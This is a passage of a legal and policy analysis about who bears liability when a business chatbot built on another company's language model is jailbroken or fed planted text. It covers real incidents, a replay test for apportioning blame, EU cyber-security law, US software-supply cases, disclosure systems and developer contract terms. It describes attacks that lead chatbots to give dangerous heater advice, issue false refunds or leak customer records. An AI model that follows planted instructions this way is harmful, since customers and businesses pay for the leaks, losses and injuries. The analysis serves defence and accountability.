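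In three of the four recent cases (Lenovo, Eurostar and Meta), ordinary controls on permissions, identity or output would have prevented the harm that occurred or that researchers warned about, without any change to the model. Chipotle could have blocked outside programs from using Pepper and capped the number of questions per user, but people could still have got some free programming help in the chat window. The dealership's case also suggests that ordinary controls can prevent harm, because the dealership already had the control that mattered.

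The deploying business also fixed the problem in all four recent cases. None of the reports mentions a developer retraining its model in response. This is good evidence for holding the deploying business responsible when the loss comes from the systems or data a chatbot can access, as with the retailer's false refunds and the leaked address.

But five cases can't show how often models are to blame. Nobody knows how many business chatbots exist, how many have been successfully attacked, or how many companies repaired the damage without announcing it. The cases that become public are also unlikely to be typical. Security researchers may test a company's website under its disclosure programme, and a flaw that exposes cookies is easy to demonstrate in a screenshot. But a customer who gets bad advice about a gas heater from a chatbot may never realise that someone attacked the chatbot.

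None of the five cases involves physical injury from dangerous advice, so they provide almost no evidence about the burn. They also don't show who paid in the end. OpenAI could have given Lenovo a discount, or Chipotle could have had a dispute with its supplier, without the public hearing about it. Nobody published a test of whether another model would have resisted the same attack, which a court would need to know to decide whether the developer or the modifier was to blame.

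### Running the original model again

Hacker and Holweg propose tracing a fault by running a preserved copy of the original model under the same conditions as the modified one and checking whether it also produces the harmful output. If it doesn't do so more often than chance would explain, the modification must be the cause and only the modifier is liable. If it does, the original developer is liable. If the original model and the modification both contributed, the developer and the modifier may be jointly and severally liable.

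Suppose the retailer has a record of the burned customer's whole conversation, including the text the attacker planted. Testers run it 1,000 times on the original model and 1,000 times on the vendor's fine-tuned version, with the retailer's system prompt and settings unchanged. They count how many answers contain the dangerous directions. Three possible results are:

| Original model fails | Fine-tuned model fails | Likely source of the weakness |
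| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 times | 60 times | The vendor's fine-tuning |
| 58 times | 60 times | The original model |
| 20 times | 60 times | Both |

With the first result, the vendor would have to pay. The original model might still fail occasionally, since a model that averages 3 failures in 1,000 runs has about a 5 per cent chance of completing 1,000 runs without one. But such a low failure rate couldn't explain the vendor's 60 failures.

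In the second incident, there is no good evidence that fine-tuning made the model weaker. Even if the original and fine-tuned versions were equally weak, testers would see a gap of two or more failures between them in nearly nine out of ten experiments. The weakness was already in the original model, and its developer is liable.

The third result is the difficult one. If the two versions were equally weak, a gap of 40 failures would occur by chance less than once in 100,000 experiments, so fine-tuning clearly did some damage. But the original model was already failing 2 per cent of the time. The two companies would have to divide her loss, and Hacker and Holweg don't give a formula for this. One simple approach is to attribute 40 of the 60 failures, or two-thirds, to the fine-tuning. The vendor would then bear €60,000 of a €90,000 loss and the developer €30,000. This assumes that the fine-tuned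 model kept all of the original's failures, but it may have lost some.

The same method can test the retailer's contribution. The testers keep the vendor's model but replace the retailer's system prompt with one the vendor recommends. If the failures fall from 60 to 5, the retailer's prompt caused most of them.

Hacker and Holweg don't specify what failure rate the original model must exceed to fail the test. A single failure already proves that the model's rate isn't zero, so "statistically significant" has to mean significantly above some other rate. If the law tolerates 5 failures in 1,000 under this kind of attack, 20 is far too many to be bad luck, but if it tolerates 30, the original model passes. Somebody still has to decide what rate the public is entitled to expect, because the experiment can measure only how often the model fails.

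Even when the original model does well in testing, the developer may still be responsible if it knew of a weakness and didn't warn those who modified the model.

The test works only when the harm is in the model's output. In Lenovo's case, the original GPT-4 would have written the same web code nearly every time someone asked, so applying the test mechanically would have made OpenAI liable for a flaw in Lenovo's website. In Meta's case, if the company's explanation is right, the test would have found nothing wrong with any version of the model. The test should therefore come second, after someone checks whether the product around the model would have been unsafe with any model.

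### Random outputs and tailored attacks

A language model normally chooses each token partly at random, so its answer to the same question can be safe one time and dangerous another, and a single replay in a courtroom proves very little. If the original model fails once in 500 attempts on average, testers would see no failures in 100 runs 82 per cent of the time, and they would need about 1,500 runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one.

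Testers can reduce the randomness by lowering a setting called temperature, but then they are no longer testing the chatbot the customer used. They also have to use the customer's exact wording. Hacker and Holweg cite research in which adding redundant words to a question made a model's answers much worse.

Repeating the exact attack also has a drawback, because attackers usually adjust their text until it works on the chatbot they are targeting. Text tailored to the vendor's version may fail on the original, even if another hour's work would have broken the original too. The experiment would then unfairly clear the developer. A fairer comparison would also give testers equal time to attack each version and compare how far they got.

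### Models that change and records that go missing

A developer that hosts its model can change the model or its filters without changing the model's name. Suppose the attack happens in March, the developer retrains the model in May, and the court's expert runs the test in September. The original model now refuses every time, so the vendor is blamed for a weakness the developer has since fixed. Some developers let businesses stay on a version identified by its date, which helps until the developer retires that version.

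The deploying business also makes changes to its chatbot. When a customer got the delivery company DPD's chatbot to swear at him in January 2024, DPD blamed a faulty system update, according to CX Foundation. A fault introduced by an update may last only a few days, so an expert who examines the chatbot later may not find it.

Quick repairs are desirable, but they make it harder to tell whose weakness the attackers used, because a company that doesn't save a copy of the system first may destroy the only evidence. Lenovo and Eurostar had fixed their chatbots before the public heard about the flaws, and Meta took its tool offline the same day. Donald wrote, in a passage Willing quotes, that Pen Test Partners still didn't know how Eurostar had fixed the problems or whether it had fixed all of them.

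To repeat the burned customer's conversation, the testers need the words on her screen, the system prompt, any documents the chatbot looked up, the planted text, the model's exact version and settings, and a record of what each filter did. The retailer may never have recorded some of this. It may also have deleted her conversation after a month to comply with data protection law, which discourages companies from keeping personal data longer than necessary.

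Even large companies have incomplete records. Meta wrote to Nebraska that it did not know what personal information, if any, the attackers had accessed. Records can also be wrong. Eurostar's server accepted earlier messages that the user could have altered, so a stored conversation might contain text that neither the customer nor the chatbot had written. Because Eurostar had lost track of Donald's report, it might also have been unable to show a court when it first learned of the flaws.

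Hacker and Holweg recommend keeping an audit trail and comparing the two versions before release. This is probably the vendor's best protection, because a comparison made before the attack doesn't depend on anyone's memory or on a model that has since changed. However, it covers only the questions the vendor thought to ask.

### No access to the original

Unless the vendor downloaded the model's weights, the vendor and the customer need the developer's cooperation to run the test, and the developer has little reason to help someone trying to blame it. A court may be able to order disclosure, but Wang and colleagues expect long chains of companies and modifications to make lawsuits slower and more expensive.

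Hacker and Holweg suggest a voluntary repository where developers deposit reference copies of their models. The files range from gigabytes to terabytes, so storing them is feasible. If a developer hadn't deposited its model, a court could presume that the fault lay in the original model, and the developer would have to prove otherwise. It could do this with documents, or by letting a neutral expert examine the model in confidence. They think the presumption would need new legislation.

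The presumption makes sense, because it puts the burden on the company that has the evidence. The repository is harder to defend. A single store of the leading companies' models would be an attractive target for thieves. It would also contain only the models, without the filters that developers usually add to a hosted service. The bare model might fail 200 times in 1,000 when the service the vendor paid for would have failed 20 times. A neutral expert would get a more useful answer by testing the service on the developer's own servers, with the right version and filters, provided the developer had kept them.

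## What software security law does about flaws inherited from suppliers

Businesses were selling products built from other companies' code long before they had chatbots. An ordinary shopping app contains many components its maker didn't write, and a security flaw in one of them can make the app insecure. Legislators and regulators have already addressed this problem, usually by making the seller responsible for choosing components carefully and dealing with flaws it learns about, whoever wrote the code.

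### The Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) sets security requirements for products with digital elements (hardware and software that connect to a device or network). Most of its duties fall on the manufacturer, which is the company that markets a product under its own name, whether it developed the product itself or had someone else develop it. The duty to report attacks has applied since 11 September 2026, and the Act applies in full from 11 December 2027.

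Under Article 13, a manufacturer has to exercise due diligence when it builds in a component from someone else, so that the component doesn't make the product insecure. The riskier the component, the more checking the manufacturer has to do. A recital suggests checking whether:

- the component carries the CE marking, which shows that its maker declares it complies with the Act;
- its maker regularly issues security updates;
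- public databases list any known vulnerabilities in it;
- it passes additional security tests.

After the sale, the manufacturer has to handle vulnerabilities in the whole product, including the components it bought. This duty lasts at least five years, unless the product will be used for less time. A manufacturer that finds a flaw in a component must tell the component's maker and deal with the flaw in its own product. If it writes a fix, it must share it with the component's maker.

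A manufacturer must also tell the authorities when it learns that a malicious actor has exploited a vulnerability in its product, or that a severe security incident has occurred. *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026), from the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, explains the deadlines. The manufacturer has 24 hours from learning of the exploitation or incident to send an early warning, and 72 hours from the same point to send a fuller notification. For an exploited vulnerability, the final report is due within 14 days after a corrective measure becomes available. For a severe incident, it is due within a month of the fuller notification.

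These reporting duties also cover products sold before December 2027, and they continue after the support period ends, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin. They cover flaws in a supplier's component too, but the law firm Addleshaw Goddard says a manufacturer has to report such a flaw to the authorities only if someone has exploited it in the manufacturer's own product. The manufacturer doesn't have to tell the component's maker about a flaw if it can confirm that the maker already knows.

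Breaking the main duties can cost a manufacturer up to €15 million or 2.5 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Cyber Resilience Act doesn't compensate victims, but according to a recital, a manufacturer may be liable under the Product Liability Directive if a lack of security updates causes damage. Sending a notification doesn't by itself increase the sender's liability. This removes one reason for a company to keep quiet, although a claimant could still try to use the underlying facts against it.

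### When a chatbot falls under the Act

The retailer's chatbot probably isn't covered if customers use it only in a web browser. Under the European Commission's final guidance, published on 27 July 2026, software running remotely is not a product just because people can access it. According to Addleshaw Goddard, an app that someone installs on a phone is covered, but a web application that people use only through a browser normally isn't. The guidance isn't legally binding, but Lewis Silkin expects national authorities to follow it.

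If the retailer puts the same chatbot in a shopping app that customers download, the app is a product and the retailer is its manufacturer. The Act then also covers remote data processing that the app needs for one of its functions, provided the retailer designed and developed the software or had someone do so under its responsibility. Under the March 2026 draft of the European Commission's *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* (2026), a contractor's software meets that last condition if the contractor built it solely for the manufacturer and to its specifications, but software that the manufacturer merely licenses does not, even if it is slightly modified.

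Under the draft, licensed online software that a product depends on is similar to a third-party component. The manufacturer must assess the software's risks, protect the product against them and exercise due diligence on the supplier. A hosted language model fits this description fairly well.

| Set-up | Likely position under the Act |
| --- | --- |
| Chatbot on the retailer's website, used only in a browser | Outside, unless the site supports the function of a covered product |
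| Chatbot in the retailer's downloaded app | The app is covered, along with server software that the retailer wrote or commissioned for it; a licensed hosted model is treated much like a component |
| Chatbot that lets customers control an internet-connected heater | Part of the heater product if the heater's maker developed or commissioned the chatbot |
| Support software that the vendor sells for installation on the retailer's computers | The vendor's software is a covered product |
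| Model that other companies reach only through an API | Probably not a product by itself |

The final row matters most for an inherited weakness. If the retailer finds that the hosted model in its app is easy to jailbreak, it must tell the model's developer and protect its own app. But if the hosted model isn't itself a product, the Cyber Resilience Act doesn't require the developer to fix the weakness. The developer may have duties under other laws, such as the AI Act's cybersecurity rules for models with systemic risk. The EU's NIS 2 Directive also requires cloud computing companies above a certain size to manage security risks, and may cover some developers that host models.

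The Act regulates products and leaves online services largely to other laws, so it gives more protection to a customer who opens the chatbot in an app than to one who opens it in a browser. This is odd, because the attack and the damage could be identical.

It is also uncertain whether every jailbreak of a covered chatbot is a "vulnerability". The Act defines the term broadly enough to include any weakness that a cyber threat can exploit. A jailbreak that exposes customer records or triggers false refunds clearly affects the security of data or functions. Dangerous advice about a patio heater is harder to classify, because the attacker may not have stolen anything or broken into any system. The burned customer could argue that the attacker corrupted one of the chatbot's functions, but the Act's reporting rules are much better suited to data theft than to bad advice.

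Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) notes that the Commission may publish further guidance on how the Act interacts with the AI Act. The text already provides that a covered product that is also a high-risk AI system counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirement if it meets the Cyber Resilience Act's requirements and its official declaration of conformity demonstrates the necessary protection. This rule might benefit an installed program that interviews job applicants, but an ordinary shopping assistant wouldn't need it.

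### Free models and modified models

The Act generally doesn't treat free and open-source software as a commercial product unless someone makes money from it. A company can bring such software within the Act by charging for it, using it to sell other services, or requiring users to hand over personal data for unrelated purposes.

An organisation that gives sustained support to open-source software intended for commercial use can be an open-source software steward, which has lighter duties. Stewards must have a cybersecurity policy that encourages secure development and the sharing of information about vulnerabilities, and they must cooperate with the authorities. They must also report exploited vulnerabilities to the extent that they are involved in developing the software. Authorities can't fine stewards for breaking these rules.

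It is unclear how many open-weight models qualify for this treatment. The Act defines open-source software as software whose source code is openly shared and whose licence lets people freely use, modify and redistribute it. But some developers publish a model's weights without the code or data used to train it, or forbid certain uses. The Act also defines software as computer code, and weights are numbers that code uses, so they may not count as software. An authority could reasonably treat the weights and the program that runs them as one component, but the text doesn't settle this.

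A lenient rule for the model's maker does little to reduce the vendor's own duties. The vendor must do due diligence even on free components that nobody has placed on the market, so a vendor that builds a covered product on a university's free model still has to check the model.

Under Article 22, the vendor may also become a manufacturer by substantially modifying someone else's product. A modification is substantial if it affects compliance with the Act's security requirements or changes the product's intended purpose. The new manufacturer is responsible for the part it changed, or for the whole product if the change affects overall security. Unlike the test in the AI Act guidelines on modified models, this one doesn't depend on computing power, so a small amount of fine-tuning could count if it made a covered product much easier to attack.

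Addleshaw Goddard adds that a company that assembles components into a new product and sells it under its own name is the manufacturer of the whole product, even if it adapted some of the components first. A vendor selling installable support software would normally be in this position, so it couldn't limit its responsibility to the fine-tuning.

### Three American cases about other companies' code

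The United States has no general equivalent of the Cyber Resilience Act, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, and people whose data leaks can sue.

In August 2014, years before the flaw in its support chatbot, Lenovo began selling laptops in the United States with VisualDiscovery, a program made by Superfish, already installed. The program showed shoppers advertisements for products similar to those they were looking at. To do this on encrypted websites, it replaced each site's security certificate, which browsers use to check that a site is genuine, with one of its own. It protected these certificates so poorly that attackers could have impersonated a bank's website without triggering a browser warning.

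The FTC took action against Lenovo, which had sold the laptops. It alleged that Lenovo had failed to take reasonable steps to assess the security of third-party software before installing it, and so hadn't discovered the problem. In September 2017 Lenovo settled with the FTC and 32 states without admitting the allegations. It agreed to pay the states $3.5 million and to run a security programme for its preinstalled software for 20 years, with outside audits. Buyers also brought a class action, which settled for $8.3 million, with Lenovo paying $7.3 million and Superfish $1 million.

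Lenovo paid 88 per cent of the class settlement for a flaw that Superfish had created. The parties negotiated that split, so it isn't a precedent for dividing blame. But the FTC's case is a good guide to what regulators expect from the company that chooses a component. Lenovo could have tested Superfish's program, VisualDiscovery, before putting it on its laptops, or declined to install it. The retailer can similarly test a chatbot before opening it to customers, although testing is less reliable for finding jailbreaks than it would have been for finding that VisualDiscovery replaced websites' certificates.

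Log4j raised the question of what a company must do after a flaw becomes public. Volunteers at the Apache Software Foundation maintain Log4j, a free program that Java software uses to record events. In December 2021 the public learned that certain text could make Log4j fetch and run an attacker's code. An enormous number of products contained Log4j, often without their users' knowledge.

On 4 January 2022 the FTC warned that it would use its full legal authority against companies that failed to take reasonable steps to protect consumers from the Log4j flaw and similar known ones. It cited Equifax, the credit reporting company, which had left a known flaw in another Apache program unpatched. Attackers exposed the data of 147 million people, and Equifax agreed to pay up to $700 million to settle the resulting government actions.

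The FTC directed its warning at the businesses using Log4j, and acknowledged that the volunteers who maintain such software often lack resources. Holding the businesses responsible makes sense when they can install a free patch. It would be harsh to do the same for a jailbroken model if the business had no patch to install, but a retailer that kept using an old downloaded model long after its developer released a safer one would be in much the same position as Equifax.

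Of the three, MOVEit is the most like an inherited weakness that a deploying business can't repair. Companies use MOVEit, made by Progress Software, to transfer large files. In May 2023 the criminal group Clop began exploiting a flaw in it before Progress had issued a patch. The security firm Emsisoft counted more than 2,700 organisations and over 90 million people affected. The flaw allowed SQL injection, a long-known kind of attack that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre compares with prompt injection.

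Many of the resulting lawsuits went to a single federal court in Massachusetts. The claimants sued Progress for selling insecure software, and sued organisations that had used MOVEit, or had hired suppliers that used it, for failing to protect the data. On 31 July 2025 Judge Allison Burroughs dismissed some claims in a group of test cases, but allowed negligence claims to proceed against both Progress and companies that had used its software. She decided only whether the allegations were legally sufficient, not whether any company had been careless.

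The MOVEit ruling somewhat supports the view that a court needn't choose one company to hold responsible at the start of a case. Progress may have written the software carelessly, and a customer may have carelessly left years of old files where the software could reach them. The customer couldn't have patched a flaw it hadn't been told about, but it could have deleted the files. The equivalent precaution for a chatbot would be to limit which customer records the model can open.

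### Security duties by role

The British government's Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI, published in January 2025, sets out 13 principles and assigns duties under them to different companies. A "developer", such as the vendor that fine-tunes a model, creates or adapts an AI model or system. A "system operator", such as the retailer, embeds or deploys one. A company that does both has both sets of duties.

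| Subject | What the code asks of developers | What it asks of system operators |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Threats the developer can't resolve | Tell system operators about them | Take them into account in their own risk planning and tell users |
| Suppliers | Use secure supply-chain processes and re-test released models they intend to use | Do the same; record why they chose any poorly documented model |
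| Permissions | Give the system only the access it needs | Give the system only the access it needs |
| Testing | Test models and systems before release; share the findings | Test the system before deployment, with the developer's help |
| Updates | Provide security updates where possible, and have a plan for when they can't | Pass updates on and tell users before the model changes |
| Model changes | Help operators evaluate changes, for example with previews and numbered versions | Evaluate how a change affects their system |
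| Monitoring | Watch the model's performance where appropriate | Record what the system and its users do, and look for unusual behaviour |
| Reports of flaws | Publish a policy for receiving them | Publish a policy for receiving them |

The code is voluntary. Anyone who wants to comply with it must follow some of its provisions, while others, including sharing test findings and helping with model changes, are recommendations.

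ETSI, a European standards organisation, turned the code into a technical specification in April 2025. In January 2026 it announced a full European Standard, EN 304 223, with the same 13 principles. A company can now promise in a contract to meet the standard, and a claimant can point to it as evidence of what a careful company does. But under the Cyber Resilience Act, meeting a standard creates a legal presumption of compliance only if the EU has published a reference to it in its Official Journal for this purpose.

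The code's rule about unresolved threats is particularly useful for jailbreaks. Developers have to tell the retailer which known threats they can't resolve, so that the retailer can plan for them, but they don't have to promise perfect safeguards.

Earlier guidance put even more emphasis on the developer. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, with partners in other countries, published *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development* in November 2023. The guidelines advise suppliers of AI components to take responsibility for the security of companies and users further down the chain, because these often can't see or understand the risks. If a supplier can't remove a risk, it should tell them what risk they are accepting and how to use the component safely.

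The British code and the ETSI standard show that duties can apply to every company without being vague. A retailer that gave its chatbot more access than it needed can't blame the developer for that choice, and a developer that hid poor test results can't expect the retailer to have planned for them. But neither document specifies how many successful attacks are too many, so a court would still have to judge whether the testing was good enough.

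### Listing and patching a weakness

Security teams usually handle a vulnerability by identifying the faulty component, listing the affected versions and installing a corrected one. The flaw in the Log4j library was hard to fix because so many products contained the library, but a company that found an affected version knew what to replace.

A jailbreak is much harder to describe in this way. The same attack may succeed only twice in 100 attempts, and may work again after a small change in wording. It may also work on several developers' models. Almost every model is vulnerable to some attack, so a database entry saying that version 4.1 of a model is vulnerable would be of little use to the retailer. A more useful entry would describe the kind of question asked, how often the attack succeeded, the settings used in the test and the measures that made the attack succeed less often.

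A software bill of materials, which lists a product's components, has a similar limitation. The Act requires manufacturers to keep one that covers at least the product's main components. It can include the name of the model in the retailer's app, but the name doesn't show what the vendor used to fine-tune the model or whether the fine-tuning weakened its safeguards. If the developer hosts the model, it may also change the model without changing the name.

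A complete fix for jailbreaks may not exist either. The Act requires manufacturers to address and remediate vulnerabilities, and its annex generally forbids selling a product with known exploitable vulnerabilities, subject to an assessment of the product's risks. It seems too strict to count every possible jailbreak as such a vulnerability, because almost no app with a language model could then comply. According to Orrick, the Commission accepts that manufacturers can't eliminate all cybersecurity risk, but they may sell a product only if they have sufficiently addressed the risks that remain. If the available measures aren't enough, the manufacturer may have to change the product's design, functions or intended purpose.

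This rule transfers quite well to chatbots. If some attacks can still trigger false refunds, the retailer can lower the refund limit or remove the refund tool without waiting for a perfect model.

Changing the product works less well against dangerous advice, because refund limits and permission settings cannot contain it. A duty to patch makes sense for a developer that hosts its model, but the retailer can only choose another version, add protection around the model or switch the chatbot off.

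### When a hosted model changes

When a developer updates a hosted model, its customers don't have to find and replace the faulty component themselves, the way companies had to with Log4j. But an update can make the model worse at something the retailer tested, possibly without anyone telling the retailer.

In its draft guidance on cloud services, the European Commission says that a major change by an outside cloud supplier shouldn't count as a substantial modification of the manufacturer's product, because the manufacturer isn't responsible for that supplier's software. The Commission encourages manufacturers to have suppliers tell them about changes. A manufacturer that learns of a change may need to revise its risk assessment, adjust its own protections or find another supplier.

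That spares the retailer a formal reassessment every time the developer changes the model, but encouragement isn't much help if a large developer refuses to give notice. The British code's advice on previews and numbered versions would help more, because the retailer could test the new model before its customers used it.

The retailer can also detect some changes itself. Suppose an update raises the share of dangerous answers in its standard test from 0.5 per cent to 3 per cent. If the retailer runs 100 test attacks every night, it should see three or four dangerous answers in an average week before the update and about 21 afterwards. This inexpensive test might reveal the problem before a customer gets hurt, but it wouldn't detect a new weakness on a topic the retailer never included.

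A manufacturer covered by the Act may have to support its app for five years, while the developer of the model inside it may retire that model much sooner. The manufacturer can consider the support periods of important components when it sets its own, but the five-year minimum still applies if people will use the app for that long. The manufacturer therefore needs an app that can switch to another model, and it has to repeat its safety tests after switching.

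The duty to choose software suppliers with care also applies to model suppliers, provided it doesn't require a small shop to find flaws that professional testers missed. The retailer can ask for test results on questions about its products, information about fine-tuning, notice of changes and a contact for urgent problems. If one supplier provides all of this and another provides none, the retailer would find it hard to defend choosing the second to save €20 a month. If no supplier will provide it, the retailer has a stronger reason to keep the chatbot away from gas, refunds and customer records.

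### Getting reports to every affected business

Even a good vulnerability report does little for other businesses using the same model if the developer doesn't share it with them. Suppose a researcher finds a way to make a florist's chatbot reveal customer records, and the weakness comes from a model that 5,000 businesses use. The florist can fix its own permissions, and the developer can start work on the model, but the other 4,999 businesses may still be giving their chatbots access to records that an attacker can steal.

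Shayne Longpre, Kevin Klyman and colleagues proposed a better system in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025). They argue that outside researchers find flaws that developers miss, but often lack a clear way to report them or fear legal action and account bans. Their paper covers safety and trustworthiness problems as well as conventional security bugs, so it would include a model that gives dangerous heater advice. They make three proposals:

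- researchers should use standard flaw reports, which identify the system and version, describe the problem and allow others to reproduce it;
- developers should run disclosure programmes with a broad scope and protect researchers who follow the rules from legal action;
- a coordination centre should help distribute reports to all the companies and authorities that a flaw may affect.

The first two proposals would have helped the researchers who reported Eurostar's flaws, received no answer and then faced a suggestion of blackmail. The coordination centre matters most for inherited weaknesses because, as Longpre and colleagues point out, many flaws transfer between models, so telling only one developer may leave other developers' customers exposed.

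The Cyber Resilience Act already provides part of such a system. A manufacturer reports an exploited flaw through one platform, which sends the report to ENISA and national cybersecurity teams, including those in other EU countries where the product is available. The manufacturer must also inform affected users. Once a fix or other protective measure exists, ENISA, with the manufacturer's agreement, adds the publicly known vulnerability to a European database that businesses can check.

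But these rules don't ensure that every business using a model learns of a flaw in it. A retailer with a browser-only chatbot normally has no duty to report under the Act. A retailer with an app has to tell the component's maker about the flaw, but doesn't have to tell the other retailers that use the component. If the component is a hosted model outside the Act's scope, the Act doesn't require its developer to warn them either.

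A developer with API customers has their account details and can contact them directly, but some of those customers are vendors that supply many retailers. If 5,000 retailers get the model through vendors, and each company in the chain passes on a warning 80 per cent of the time, an average of 64 per cent of the retailers, or 3,200, will receive it. If another modifier stands between the developer and the vendors, the average falls to 2,560. When companies download the weights instead, the developer may not know whom to contact.

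The Cyber Resilience Act has a tracing rule that could help with the products it covers. Companies must be able to tell authorities who supplied them with a product and, where the information is available, which other companies they supplied. They must keep this information for ten years. A similar record for models would let a coordination centre trace a weakness from the developer to the vendors and then to their customers. Small businesses wouldn't need access to the whole record, which would contain commercial secrets and could help attackers choose targets.

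Publishing every detail of a successful attack would be a mistake while many chatbots remain vulnerable. Addleshaw Goddard says manufacturers should follow a component maker's reporting procedures, particularly where disclosing a flaw before it is patched could increase the danger. A jailbreak may stay usable for longer than an ordinary software flaw because retraining often blocks only some versions of the attack. The developer needs enough detail to reproduce the failure, but the retailer mainly needs to know which answers or tools are affected, how serious the problem is and what to restrict. For example, warning the retailer to stop its chatbot from opening other customers' records can protect those customers without revealing the text of the attack.

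## How far contracts and insurance can move the loss

If no law requires the developer to warn the retailer about a jailbreak or pay for the damage, the retailer can ask for both in its contract. But large developers' standard terms leave nearly all of the loss with the business that bought access to the model.

These terms don't bind the burned customer, and Article 15 of the EU's Product Liability Directive stops companies from using them to limit what they owe her under the directive. But the terms can affect whether the company that ends up with the bill can pay it.

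### What developers promise

Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, a business gets access to the model "as is", with no promise that the answers will be accurate or fit for a particular purpose. The business has to judge whether they suit its use and whether a person should check them first. It must also tell its users not to rely on factual statements without checking them independently. The Air Canada case and the directive's treatment of warnings suggest that this notice protects Anthropic better than it protects the retailer.

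OpenAI went slightly further in its May 2025 Services Agreement, promising that its services would match their documentation in all material respects. If the documentation stated that at most 1 in 1,000 attacks of a certain kind succeed, and the retailer's tests found that 50 in 1,000 did, the retailer would have a good claim for breach of contract. If the documentation gives no figure, the promise is of little use against jailbreaks. OpenAI replaced this agreement on 1 January 2026. According to ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms, the new version keeps the limit on liability, compulsory arbitration and OpenAI's right to suspend customers.

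Suppliers may rarely promise even that much. According to stateofai.pages.dev, 17 per cent of AI contracts include a promise to comply with the documentation, and 88 per cent of AI vendors cap their liability. The site attributes both figures to a March 2025 study by the contract-analysis company TermScout and Stanford's CodeX centre. The figures are rough at best, since the same page gives a liability cap for Anthropic that doesn't match the company's current terms.

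The contracts also offer little protection against updates that weaken a model's safeguards. Under the May 2025 agreement, OpenAI had to notify a customer only if an update materially reduced what the service could do. The customer then had five business days to decide whether to leave. A model that has become easier to jailbreak may still do everything it did before, so OpenAI might not notify the retailer. Google's cloud terms (Google, 2025) promise 12 months' notice before it discontinues a service or makes certain changes that would break a customer's software, except where there are serious security risks. This helps a business plan for a model's retirement more than it helps one whose model's safeguards have weakened unnoticed.

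### Caps and indemnities

A liability cap limits how much one company can claim from another. An indemnity is a promise to cover the other company's costs if an outsider sues it. All three developers use both:

| Term | Anthropic | OpenAI, May 2025 | Google, October 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cap on claims | Fees for the previous 12 months | Payments in the previous 12 months | Fees for the previous 12 months; $5,000 for free services |
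| Main exceptions to the cap | Indemnities | Indemnities, gross negligence, wilful misconduct | Indemnities, fraud, liability that the law doesn't allow a company to limit |
| Claims the developer covers | Intellectual property | Intellectual property | Intellectual property |
| Claims the customer covers | Claims about inputs, or about use that breaks Anthropic's policies | Claims about the customer's application, inputs or outputs, or use that breaks the agreement | Claims about the customer's application or data, or use that breaks Google's policies |

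So if a novelist sues the retailer because its chatbot copied her book, the developer will normally pay. If the burned customer sues the developer because the chatbot gave her dangerous directions, the retailer may have to pay. The cap doesn't apply to either indemnity, so the retailer could owe far more than it spent on the model.

The three clauses differ in ways that could decide a case. OpenAI's covers any third-party claim related to the customer's application, so it could apply even if the retailer did nothing wrong. It has no stated exception for a weakness in OpenAI's own model. Anthropic's is narrower, and doesn't apply to the extent that the claim arises from Anthropic's fraud, wilful misconduct, breach of the agreement or violation of the law. A retailer would argue that selling a carelessly tested model counts as breaking the law.

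Google's terms exclude claims that arise from combining the indemnifying company's technology with material that company didn't supply. The exclusion applies to the customer's indemnity as well as Google's, so the retailer could argue that it needn't cover a claim that arose from combining its chatbot with Google's model, unless the agreement required the combination. The argument is decent, but Google would reply that this reading makes the customer's indemnity for applications nearly worthless.

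A jailbreak can also put the retailer in breach of contract. Under the May 2025 agreement, OpenAI's customers may not permit end users to bypass its "safety mitigations", and an end user is anyone who uses the customer's application, including a stranger who types a jailbreak into the retailer's chatbot. The retailer would argue that it never permitted this and had tried to prevent it. Its argument is even stronger if the attacker planted text in a product review and never used the chatbot. If the retailer loses that argument, it also loses its protection from liability for OpenAI's indirect losses.

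Products still in testing come with less protection. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) exclude them from its indemnities, and Google Cloud limits its liability for most pre-release products to the lower of $25,000 and the ordinary cap. A retailer that uses a preview model in its customer chatbot to get a new feature early takes on more of the risk.

### Indemnities that depend on safeguards

Developers already write contracts that promise to defend customers who guard against jailbreaks, but only against copyright and similar claims. Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's models through its Azure service, lists its conditions in *Customer Copyright Commitment Required Mitigations*. The customer must instruct the model to avoid copyright infringement, test its product for copied material, fix significant problems and keep the test report. If people use the product for open-ended writing or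 coding, the customer must also keep Microsoft's jailbreak filter switched on. When the customer asks Microsoft to defend it, it must prove that it met these conditions.

OpenAI similarly withdraws its cover for copied output if the customer or its users disabled, ignored or didn't use relevant safety features. The cover also doesn't apply if the customer modified the output or had no right to use its fine-tuning files. Google Cloud says it offers its cover on the assumption that the customer follows responsible AI practices.

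A supplier could offer the same bargain for injuries, agreeing to pay its share if the retailer had kept the filter on, tested the chatbot's answers about gas and saved the results. Suppliers have some reason to be more cautious about injuries, because they know more about their training data than about how a customer will use a heater. But such a clause is possible to write and check, since Microsoft already requires a jailbreak filter and a test report.

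Microsoft asks its business customers to take precautions but doesn't offer them cover for injuries. A November 2024 version of its *Code of conduct for Azure OpenAI Service* required thorough testing, meaningful human oversight, and strong technical limits on the model's inputs and outputs, as appropriate for the application. A retailer that ignored these duties would have trouble blaming Microsoft. The burned customer could also use the code as evidence that the retailer knew what precautions a careful business takes.

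### The power to switch a chatbot off

A developer that hosts its model can act much faster than a court. Anthropic may suspend a customer if it reasonably believes the service is under attack or any user is breaking its policies. It promises reasonable efforts to give notice but accepts no liability for the consequences. Google normally gives a customer 24 hours to correct a policy violation, but can suspend the service immediately to protect itself or other customers.

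OpenAI's May 2025 agreement was a little more lenient. OpenAI could first ask the customer to suspend the offending user. If OpenAI suspended the whole service in an emergency, it had to make reasonable efforts to keep the suspension narrow and help restore access.

Suppose the retailer's chatbot handles 3,000 conversations a day, and each would cost €4 for an employee to handle. A five-day suspension would cost €60,000, even if a single attacker caused it. The retailer would probably recover nothing from the developer. It can protect itself by keeping a second supplier ready or by having enough staff to answer urgent questions.

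The developer's power to suspend a customer's access helps people who haven't been hurt yet. If a retailer's jailbroken chatbot is giving out dangerous instructions on a Saturday night and nobody at the retailer answers the phone, the developer can stop it. But that power also weakens one of the developer's defences, because a company that can cut off a customer within minutes can't easily argue that it had no control over what happened after it sold access, at least if it knew about the danger.

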